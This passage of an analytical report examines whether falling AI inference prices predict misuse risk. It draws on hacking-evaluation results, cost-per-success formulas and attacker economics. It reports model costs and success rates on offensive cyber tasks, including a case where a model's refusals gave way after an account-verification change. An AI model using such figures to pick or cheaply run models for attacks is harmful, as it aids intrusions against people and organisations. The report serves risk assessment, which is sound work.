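# Cost per capability as a predictor of misuse risk from frontier AI models

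## What is cost per capability, and why might it bear on misuse?

Cost per capability is the amount of money it takes to get a given result from an AI model, such as a correct answer to an exam question or a working piece of software. Buyers use these figures to choose between models. People who assess the dangers of AI now use them too, above all for hacking, to estimate how much someone would have to spend to have a model carry out an attack. Misuse here means deliberately using a model to do harm, for instance by breaking into computers, defrauding people or getting help with a weapon. Cheaper attacks might lead to more of them, though it is unclear why a lower price would matter if the model may already cost far less than an attacker can afford.

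### What the money buys

The models discussed here are large language models, which take in text and produce text. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then runs it for users. Running a trained model is called inference, and cost per capability nearly always refers to the cost of inference. Companies that sell access count text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and publish list prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that on 24 September 2026 a million output tokens cost $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $8 for OpenAI's older o3 and $0.50 for xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports input prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, with a median that fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

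A list price is a poor guide to the final bill. Many models write out long working before they answer, and providers charge for this hidden text at the output rate. In the measurements that *Switchcraft* (2026) reports, the small model GPT-5-nano produced an average of 272 output tokens per query, 206 of which the user never saw. Models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and Qwen-3.5-9B produced about twice as many from a prompt as the GPT models did. However, Zhu (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence* that bulk deals and reduced rates for repeated text can push real prices below list, by amounts that are not public. Together, these effects are large enough to reverse rankings. Chen and colleagues, whose results *The Price of Thinking* (2026) summarises, found that list prices put models in the wrong order of actual cost in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons.

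Open-weight models have no single seller. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own or rented machines, so the cost is that of the computing time.

Costs grow when a model works as an agent, because it goes through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, reading the results and trying again, and every step uses tokens. The software that supplies the tools, memory and retries is called the harness, and changing it can change both how well the same model performs and how much it costs to run. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up. *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that the center's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in instructions,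 harness and token budget. On mathematics tests, leaving out a short set of formatting instructions recommended by the developer lowered scores by 5 to 10%.

### Three ways to compare two models

Spending more usually improves a model's score, so the fullest description of a model is a curve that plots its success rate against the money spent per task. The success rate is the share of tasks the model completes within that budget. Most published comparisons use one number from the curve, and there are three common choices.

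One can compare models' scores at a fixed budget. One can also compare their fixed-score costs, the least spending each model needs to reach a given score. A third option is to compare returns to further spending, or how much each model's score rises when the budget does. An invented example shows how much the results can differ.

| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 10% |
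| $10 | 50% | 30% |
| $100 | 52% | 75% |

With a budget of $10 per task, Model A scores 50% and Model B scores 30%, but at $100 Model B leads by 75% to 52%. The larger budget therefore adds 2 percentage points for Model A and 45 for Model B. A score of 30% costs $1 per task with Model A and $10 with Model B, so Model A is a tenth of the price at that score. A score of 75% costs $100 per task with Model B, and Model A doesn't reach it at any budget in the table.

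If the maker of Model A cuts its price by 90%, the whole curve shifts to the left. What cost $10 now costs $1, and reaching a score of 30% costs a hundredth as much with Model A as with Model B. But Model A's curve was already nearly flat, so someone with $100 to spend gains almost nothing, and Model A still can't complete the hard tasks that only Model B completes. Fixed-score cost can therefore fall sharply while reach, the hardest tasks a model completes at any budget tested, stays the same. This matters a good deal for misuse, because a dangerous task may be one that a cheap model is little more likely to complete when someone spends more on it.

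Cost per success, a common measure in hacking tests, is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It too is a single number that depends on the tasks and the budget.

### How fast prices fall

The main estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems, here in mathematics, science and games of skill) falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after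 a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later.

Other methods give slower declines. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how the cost of achieving a given score on three benchmarks changed over time. They calculated cost by multiplying the tokens that models used by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, cost fell by an average of roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate varied widely by score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

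The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is the closest of the three to what a hacker might ask of an agent, since it consists of real software faults. The central estimate is a 4.7-fold yearly fall, but it rests on only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a modest rise. The impressive rates therefore describe exam questions well, but it is much less certain how far they apply to long tasks with many steps.

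Zhu gives a further reason for caution. Using a quality-adjusted index of list prices across the whole market for text and code models, he finds that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. His data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but they cover only 14 of the 87 models that mark Epoch's cheapest options, so they cannot refute the 13-fold figure. Part of the gap arises because Epoch tracks the cheapest way to get a given score, while Zhu tracks a broad market average. An attacker can choose the cheapest model, so Epoch's kind of measure is more relevant to misuse, even if its exact rate is open to doubt.

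All of these are prices for a fixed level of performance. The best performance available has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. They explain how both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper, but the next small improvement in score takes 100 times as much of it, the new best score costs 10 times as much as the old one. For example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

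Together, the two trends mean that a new capability tends to appear first at a high price in a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, and then quickly get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that on their second benchmark, the competition-mathematics test AIME, ten cents bought about the same performance as a dollar had three months earlier.

### From price to harm

A rough way to connect these prices to misuse is to write the expected harm from some kind of attack, over a year for instance, as a product of four factors:

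$$\text{expected harm} = N \times a \times p \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *a* the number of attempts each one makes, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm when one does. The product is a simplification, because ten successful break-ins at the same company do not do ten times the harm of one, and a change in one factor can also change another. But it is useful for asking which factor a fall in price is supposed to change.

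A lower inference price increases the number of attackers if some people want to attack but cannot afford the inference. There may be many such people when an attack costs $5,000, but there are probably few when it costs $50, because someone without $50 usually lacks other things an attack needs.

The most obvious way lower costs might increase misuse is by letting each attacker make more attempts. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, a fixed budget buys ten times as many. Ordinary users seem to respond to lower prices this way. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, reports some evidence that people used very cheap models for far more tasks and used more tokens in total. But it also describes many business uses where the model costs very little compared with the value of the work, and open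 models priced near zero that developers hesitate to adopt because they are not reliable enough. Attackers may resemble any of these customers, so lower prices may or may not lead them to make more attempts.

The price of inference affects an attempt's chance of success only indirectly. Cheaper inference lets an attacker buy a longer attempt for the same money, but this improves the odds only if the model's success rate is still rising with spending at that budget. The harm from each success depends mostly on the target and on what the attacker does after getting in, and token prices have little direct effect on either.

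Price might affect misuse risk because a lower price lets people make more attempts. Suppose that one in a thousand independent attempts succeeds and that a group has $5,000 for inference. At $50 an attempt, it can make 100 attempts, and its chance of at least one success is a little under 10%. At $5, it can make 1,000, and the chance rises to 63%, even though the model is no better than before. The lower price also lets someone with $20, who could not have afforded one attempt before, make four.

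The case against is that the price of inference may not be what limits an attacker with more money. Suppose that an attack needs $50 of inference and the attacker has $50,000, enough for a thousand attempts. If they make only twenty, something other than price is stopping them. They may have too few worthwhile targets, too little time, not enough skill to tell whether the model's output works, or no way to turn a break-in into money. The developer's safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans, may also prevent them from getting the model's help at all. A fall from $50 to $5 would then save them $900 and might change nothing else. Whatever actually stops an attack is its binding constraint, and easing any other constraint does little.

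Both arguments are sound on their own assumptions, but they differ on the empirical question of how often inference is the binding constraint. This depends on the threat model, meaning who is attacking, what they want, what resources they have and how harm would follow. A scammer with a million possible victims is closer to the first case, and a well-funded team targeting one particular network is closer to the second.

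How well cost predicts misuse also changes over time. Suppose an attack first becomes possible at $5,000 of inference, which a government could easily afford but most teenagers could not. If prices fell at Epoch's average rate, the same attack would cost about $385 after one year and $30 after two. The price would help predict who could afford to try the attack during those two years, but would be of very little use afterward. This timeline depends on whether a rate measured on exam questions holds for long hacking tasks, and the 13 data points on software repair are too few to settle that.

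## How is the cost of a successful attack measured, and what can the figure hide?

Hacking tests are closer to real attacks than exam questions are, and evaluators increasingly publish a price with the results. The usual figure is cost per success, which counts the money spent on failed attempts too. To see what it means for someone planning an attack, suppose that each attempt costs *C* dollars and succeeds with probability *R*, and that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. Let *n* be the average number of attempts needed. The attacker always makes one, and with probability 1 − *R* it fails and leaves them where they started, with another *n* to make on average:

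$$n = 1 + (1-R)\,n, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{1}{R} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{expected cost} = \frac{C}{R}$$

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to compare models on ordinary work such as mathematics problems. In December 2025 Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, proposed using it to judge risk. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from tests of a leading model. On a challenge about misused cryptography, 1.7% of attempts succeeded at an average of $3.81 per attempt, so a success took about 59 attempts and cost about $224. On a challenge that involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, 4.16% succeeded at $40.18 per attempt, so a success took about 24 attempts and cost about $965.

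These figures are averages, so an unlucky attacker will spend more. An attacker who spends $224 on the first challenge has about a 64% chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes 175 attempts, which cost about $667.

The successful attempts were much cheaper, at $2.87 and $7.15, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing attempt often runs on to the limit. Those figures understate the price of an attack because they leave out the failed attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for unknown flaws in the operating system OpenBSD using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost a little under $20,000, and nobody could have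 known beforehand which one would work. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so $20,000 isn't the price of a single flaw either.

### Which attackers the figure suits

Irregular argues for measuring cost per success because a low success rate can be falsely reassuring. A person who fails a task 99 times out of 100 probably lacks the skill, but a model may have the ability and show it only occasionally. If each attempt costs $1, a 1% success rate means an average of $100 per success, which many attackers can afford, and Irregular would treat such a challenge as practically solved. Cost per success also reflects price drops that leave the success rate unchanged. If a model gets 100 times cheaper without getting any better, an attack that cost $100,000 now costs $1,000.

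All of this assumes that the attacker can try again. Irregular considers groups with limited resources that attack many systems, can retry the same one, suffer little when they fail, and are hard for defenders to distinguish from harmless traffic. It excludes skilled teams, often backed by a state, that target one particular live system and must avoid being noticed. For these teams, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, close off the route or cause a political dispute, so they need a high chance of success in very few attempts.

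A small addition to the formula shows why the distinction matters so much. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a probability *d* that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting into that system is then:

$$P = \frac{R}{R + (1-R)\,d}$$

With Irregular's 1.7% success rate and a 5% risk of detection per attempt, *P* is about 26%. More money doesn't raise it, because detection limits how many attempts the attacker gets. Across many such systems, the cost per success is still $224, since each attempt still costs $3.81 and works 1.7% of the time. An attacker who can move freely to the next victim can therefore plan around $224, but the figure is close to useless for one who needs a particular victim.

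### Why the budget changes the answer

Evaluators have to limit the length of each attempt, and the limit affects both the success rate and the cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 joint study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, examined this effect. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, far more than is usual. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, software condensed the record of earlier steps so that the models could make use of the longer attempts.

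The success rate in AISI's tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at AISI's limit still cost only about $10 on average, and always less than $60. At Irregular's limit, the average cost ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few near $100. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate any single success rate precisely.

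If the success rate rises this way, cost per success has to fall at first and then rise. In the invented example below, each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, and every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0% | no finite figure |
| $2 | 5% | $40 |
| $4 | 10% | $40 |
| $8 | 15% | $53 |
| $16 | 20% | $80 |

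Cost per success is lowest when the budget per attempt is between $2 and $4. Below that range, attempts are cheap but almost all end too early to succeed. Above it, each doubling of the budget doubles the cost of an attempt but adds only 5 percentage points to the success rate. Real attempts that succeed stop early, so cost per success rises more gently than in the table, but AISI and Irregular found the same dip on their difficult tasks. Their explanation is that spending beyond the dip mostly prolongs attempts in which the model has already made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve at any budget. They suggest that evaluators plot the whole curve and find the dip to avoid overstating the cost of a success.

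That is good advice for estimating the cheapest way to collect successes, but it can mislead about the hardest tasks. AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, distinguishes between using a budget for one long attempt and spreading it over several short ones. In hacking and software tasks, the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI tests multi-step attacks on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of these would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On the evidence so far, an attacker who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would never finish it, however many attempts they paid for, and *C*/*R* at that budget has no finite value.

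### Tasks a model fails or refuses

When no attempt succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated by dividing spending by successes. Erol and colleagues set it to infinity, which is right if the true success rate is zero, but an evaluator who has seen only failures can't be sure that it is. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since failing after $10,000 is very different from failing after $2. That spending gives a rough lower bound on the cost per success. If the success rate were above about 3/*n*, a run of *n* failures would happen less than 5% of the time. If each attempt costs *C*, the cost per success is then probably at least *nC*/3, or a third of the money spent. Spending $10,000 without a success suggests a cost above roughly $3,300, while spending $2 suggests only that it is above about 67 cents.

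With only one or two successes, an estimate of the cost per success is very imprecise. Irregular's second figure, $965 per success, may come from a single success in 24 attempts, which would give the same 4.16% success rate. If so, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

Averaging over many tasks brings another problem, which *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) illustrates. The paper compares models' results from May to July 2026 on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking-competition tasks in which the contestant has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. Each model went through the set three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

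| Model | Tasks solved | Attempts refused | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $1.43 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro (limit $0.75) | 43.9% | 0 of 114 | $3.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |
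| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 of 117 | none |

GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.42 per solved task, while most of the other models in the table cost between $1 and $4. But Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts, at almost no cost, and succeeded in the other 11. The $0.42 is therefore the price of the few tasks it agreed to work on, and someone who chose it for its low cost would get nowhere with about nine tasks in ten. Claude Fable 5 refused every task before taking a single step, so it has no cost per success.

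Neither result measures what the models could do. Sol solved 87.2% of the tasks in a later run, after the testers' account had passed OpenAI's first level of verification, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things also changed between the runs. A column of prices doesn't show whether a model scored zero because it refused the tasks or because it couldn't solve them, and only a model that refused can start solving them when the user gets a different kind of account.

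The figures for cost per solved task appear to divide the cost of all three passes by the average number of tasks solved in one pass. That would explain why DeepSeek v4 Pro's total bill was $64.58, more than twice what a single pass could have cost under its limit. If so, one successful attempt costs about a third of the figure shown, or 14 cents for Sol and 39 cents for GPT-5.5. The ranking stays the same, but the figures shown would not measure the same thing as Irregular's.

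Comparing costs only on tasks that both models solve avoids rewarding a model for skipping hard tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts only tasks that both models solved every time. On those tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The comparison is fair for those tasks, but it leaves out every task that only one model could do, and those may be the dangerous ones. Results are easier to interpret when one model both solves more tasks and costs less per success. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 did both compared with GPT-5.4 on multi-stage challenges.

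### From the test price to the attacker's bill

Even when tokens are counted carefully, the estimated cost of an attack depends on the price assigned to each token, and a careless choice of price can throw it off by a factor of about thirty. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) estimates that each of Mythos Preview's attempts at AISI's cyber range cost $12,500. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) points out that this figure multiplies the full budget of 100 million tokens by the model's output price of $125 per million. Most of the tokens an agent uses are input, because it rereads its own history at every step, and providers charge much less for input, especially when the text repeats. AISI later put the cost of a run of the same length at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Mythos Preview's list price was five times theirs, so Crosley estimates a few hundred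 dollars per attempt. Nobody has published the bill for a run that finished the range, and the models AISI priced did not finish it.

For open-weight models, the cost is also uncertain because it depends on how the model is run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It based these estimates on the developers' advertised prices, although it had run the models through other providers. If attackers run the model without a provider, their cost also depends on how busy they keep the hardware.

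Attackers won't use the evaluators' harness, and the choice of harness affects how many tasks a model solves. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.2 on 40 Cybench tasks with three harnesses and a limit of eight hours per task. It solved 82.5% with the benchmark's basic harness, 87.5% with a general coding agent and 97.5% with a system the team had built for this kind of work. Kassianik and colleagues got 73.5% from the same model on almost the same tasks, using a basic harness and a $2.10 limit. AISI acknowledges that its simple harness and its 2.5-million-token cap on narrower tasks lower the success rates it measures.

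The evaluators' figure can overstate or understate an attacker's cost. A capable group that has already paid for good tools may get a lower cost per success than the evaluators did, while a beginner who can't reproduce their set-up may do much worse. None of these figures includes the cost of building the better harness.

The choice of task affects the measured cost even more than the harness does. Wang and colleagues cite an average token cost of about $147 per case for GPT-5.6 on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. Cybench tasks, which are competition puzzles, cost a dollar or two. The cost of solving such puzzles is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of attacking a browser or an operating system.

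### Defenders, checking and human time

AISI's test ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent pays no penalty for setting off an alarm. The agent also starts inside the network. These conditions make a successful attack cheaper than it would be against a well-run company, and they make retries look safer than they are. Crosley calculates that a model which finishes a range in 3 attempts out of 10 would finish at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time, but only if the target stays the same. The calculation would no longer hold if a defender changed passwords after the second attempt.

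Tests also tend to point the model at the right target. Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular tested three leading models of 2025 on ten challenges modelled on real flaws in company websites, and the models solved nine. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports a cost of under $1 per success for most of these and under $10 for the rest. When the agents had to choose their own targets across a whole domain, they found fewer of the flaws, and each one cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. That was still under $10, so the lower success rate probably mattered more for an attacker with even modest funds.

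In a real investigation at one of Wiz's customers, an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how an intruder had got in. A person found it in about five minutes. This was one case with an older model, but it shows that a low price per attempt doesn't guarantee a result.

The agent can also confirm from the flags in these challenges that it has succeeded. Without flags, Wiz Research and Irregular saw more false alarms and more exaggerated findings, which someone then has to separate from the real results. How much this costs depends on the task. Carlini and colleagues could confirm memory errors automatically, with a tool that detects them when the program runs, and had no false positives among the flaws it checked. They still paid outside professionals to validate every report before sending it to the software's maintainers. An attacker could skip that validation, but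 would still need to know which findings could be used to gain access.

Cost per success normally leaves out this labour, along with the work of building the agent and fitting it to a target. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model behind Irregular's $224 figure reports four false successes for every real one, and that a person paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to check each report. Checking five reports adds $250, for a total of $474. If token prices then fall by 90%, inference costs about $22 but the total is still $272, a fall of only 43%.

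## When does a cheaper model change what an attacker does?

Someone who attacks for money has a reason to go ahead when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

$$pG > I + O$$

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* the gain if it does, *I* the cost of inference and *O* every other cost. *O* includes tools, people's time, finding a target, turning access into money, and expected punishment. Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the attacker would pay to avoid the penalty. A 1% chance of a penalty that the attacker would pay $50,000 to avoid adds $500 to *O*, ten times as much as $50 of inference.

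A lower inference price reduces only *I*. If inference makes up a share *s* of the total cost and its price falls *k*-fold, the total falls by the fraction

$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

For the attacker who also paid someone to check the model's reports, *s* was 47%, so even free inference would have saved less than half of the total cost. A saving makes an unprofitable attack profitable only if the expected gain lies between the new total cost and the old one.

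### Two invented attackers

Suppose breaking into one company would cost an attacker $20,000, including $100 for inference. A tenfold fall in the price of inference would save $90, or 0.45% of the total. This saving would change whether the attacker goes ahead only if they expected to gain between $19,910 and $20,000, which is unlikely.

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to contact people one by one. Each target costs $1.00, of which $0.80 is for inference, and brings in $0.50 on average. The scheme loses $0.50 per target, so a profit-seeking fraudster doesn't run it. If the price of inference falls tenfold, inference costs $0.08 per target and the total is $0.28, so the scheme makes $0.22 per target. With a million targets, the price fall turns an expected loss of $500,000 into an expected profit of $220,000, although the model is no better at fraud.

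Price matters most around the point where the scheme becomes profitable. The fraudster breaks even once the price of inference has fallen about 2.7-fold, which would take less than five months at Epoch's average rate. After a tenfold fall, inference makes up only 29% of the cost, and a second tenfold fall would save about seven cents per target.

The formula assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method, so it can understate the importance of price. Suppose that the $20,000 attack includes $7,500 of skilled labour, and that a model could do the same work with $10,000 of inference. The attacker hires people because they are cheaper. If the price of inference then falls tenfold, the model can do the work for $1,000, and the attacker switches. The total cost falls to $13,410, a saving of about a third, compared with the 0.45% given by the formula. But the attacker can switch only if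 the model is capable of the work, which a price cut doesn't affect.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users neglect basic precautions but aren't regularly harmed. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explains this by the need for attacks to be profitable. An attacker's average gain has to exceed the average cost, including the cost of failed attempts, finding victims and getting the money out. Many technically easy attacks don't meet this condition.

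Herley divides attacks for money into two kinds, scalable and targeted. The cost of a scalable attack hardly grows with the number of targets, so a spammer who doubles the number of recipients pays very little more. The cost of a targeted attack grows in proportion to the number of targets, because each victim takes separate effort. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. This may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

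Scalable attacks reach millions of people, but only a few types of attack scale, and those are so visible that they attract both defenders and rival criminals. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so needs victims who are worth more than average and whose value an outsider can see. Such victims are rare. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth.

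Getting into a bank account may also be easier than getting money out of it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than of passwords, limits this kind of theft, and he cites reports of stolen bank credentials selling for fractions of a penny on the dollar. A model that made passwords cheaper to steal would give thieves more of them, when they already struggle to use the ones they have.

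### The cost of unsuitable victims

An attacker usually can't tell in advance who will pay. Let *f* be the fraction of people who would yield a profit, *G* the net gain from each of them and *C* the cost of pursuing anyone. Attacking everybody pays if the gains from the suitable victims exceed the losses on the rest:

$$fG > (1-f)\,C, \quad\text{so}\quad f > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

If an attacker spends $1 pursuing each person and each victim hands over $100, the scheme makes a profit only if more than one person in 100 is a suitable target. If pursuing each person costs ten cents instead, just over one in 1,000 is enough.

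When attacking everyone is unprofitable, the attacker has to select people by imperfect signs such as their job or address. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley shows how much this limits the number of victims. In his example, 2,000 people out of 200 million are suitable targets, and each of them is worth 100 times the cost of an attack. The most profitable strategy reaches only 80 of them, because reaching more would mean pursuing so many unsuitable people that the extra cost would exceed the extra gain.

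Herley's figure of 80 is for an attacker who, given one suitable person and one unsuitable person, picks the suitable one 90% of the time. His other figures imply about four victims at that accuracy and about 70 at 95%. They can also be used to calculate the effect of a tenfold drop in the cost of pursuing each person.

| Accuracy in picking the suitable person | Victims at the original cost | Victims at a tenth of the cost |
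|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 104 |
| 95% | 70 | 412 |
| 99% | 642 | 1,188 |

The attacker with 90% accuracy gains most, finding about 27 times as many victims, while the one with 99% accuracy finds not quite twice as many. Cheap attempts partly make up for poor judgement about whom to attack. The less accurate attacker also has to pursue about 58,000 people who yield nothing to find those 104 victims, which is affordable only because each costs so little. These gains require the whole cost of pursuing someone to fall tenfold, which cheaper inference can't achieve unless inference makes up more than 90% of that cost.

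In "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?", Herley argues that they do it to avoid replies from people who won't pay. Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes the scammer's time. An absurd story about Nigerian millions puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay. A more plausible story would draw more replies, including more from eventual victims, but would make less money. If a model could handle the correspondence for a few cents, scammers would have less reason to put people off, and the plausible story might make more money.

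Herley's model assumes that the attacker knows how common suitable victims are and has no competitors. Without these advantages, the attacker would reach even fewer people. The model also treats the risk of arrest as negligible. Where that risk is real, pursuing 58,000 people could be dangerous for the attacker no matter how little inference costs.

### If a model can tailor each attack

Herley's division depends on human effort being expensive. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models could remove it. Until now, attackers have had to choose between depth, meaning a lot of effort on one valuable target, and breadth, meaning the same crude attack on millions. A model that can read a victim's files and adapt to them would allow both at once. They write the value of an attack as

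$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per victim}) \times (\text{number of victims}) - (\text{cost of developing the attack})$$

Models could increase what an attacker earns from each victim by working out what that victim would pay most to protect. They could also lower the cost of developing an attack. Criminals have mostly left programs with few users alone, because a program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier. If the development cost fell far enough, attacking these programs would become profitable too.

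In one experiment, researchers searched half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300, but nearly a third of its results were wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5% wrong, but cost $60 to $100 even on the cheapest services. The researchers calculate that the model is the better choice if a password is worth more than 40 cents. Their calculation favours the conventional tool because it omits the cost of weeding out wrong results. If the model's price fell tenfold, the threshold would drop to about three cents. Inference is nearly the whole cost of this task, so a price fall could determine whether anyone attempts it.

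Carlini, Nasr and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes matter little, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This holds when a failed attempt has almost no other consequences for the attacker. The loss is larger when a person has to check the results or a failure alerts the defender.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) makes a similar argument about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Its prototype, which uses a model to run the whole attack, needed about $0.70 of inference per run. Average payouts had passed $2 million by 2025, and gangs favoured large targets over many small ones. *Ransomware 3.0* argues that automation would make smaller victims worth attacking because it removes the need for skilled staff. If so, the change comes from replacing wages with 70 cents of inference. A further fall from 70 cents to seven cents would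 make very little difference, even for a victim who paid only $1,000. The 70 cents also doesn't cover collecting the money, which Herley found to be very difficult.

### Attackers who care little about cost

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues leave states out of their argument, partly because states already have the resources they need. Slayton's study of sabotage by states, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), supports this. Its main case is Stuxnet, a computer worm designed by the United States and Israel that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010. Slayton disputes the common view that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) still finds no consensus on the question.

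Slayton estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. But both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so neither is likely to have focused on cost. For the attackers, *pG* was so far above *I* + *O* that even halving the total cost would not have changed their decision. That decision also depended more on how much they valued the programme than on what the attack achieved, since the worm delayed the programme by less than three months.

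The largest costs were for skilled people and intelligence. Slayton explains in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that sabotaging a centrifuge takes knowledge of the physical process, which engineers often pass on without writing down. Getting that knowledge required spies on the ground. She argues more generally that an operation's cost depends on how complex its goal is and how well an organisation manages complicated technology. A capable organisation can do the same job with fewer resources, so no single price applies to every attacker.

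In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Brandon Valeriano (2017) objected that Stuxnet was a likely outlier and doubted that anyone can separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. He thought Slayton had not followed up her point about skill or examined what motivates leaders, if cost doesn't. He also rejected her doubts about estimating an operation's chance of success, because many breaches are public and organisations run war games and cyber ranges.

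In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton replied that she had compared skills, not weapons, and had devoted more than a quarter of the article to skill. She wrote that leaders focused on the value they attached to the nuclear programme. She also defended Stuxnet as an influential case that many states would like to imitate. That justifies studying it, but doesn't make its costs typical, and one act of physical sabotage is weak evidence of what states spend on ordinary spying.

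Her answer about probabilities matters for cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts. Intruders rarely reveal those failures. An organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise told her that his team didn't count attempts and that the exercises weren't realistic enough to provide good data. Evaluators of AI agents can record every failed attempt and its price, but tests without active defenders are also unrealistic.

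### When defenders respond

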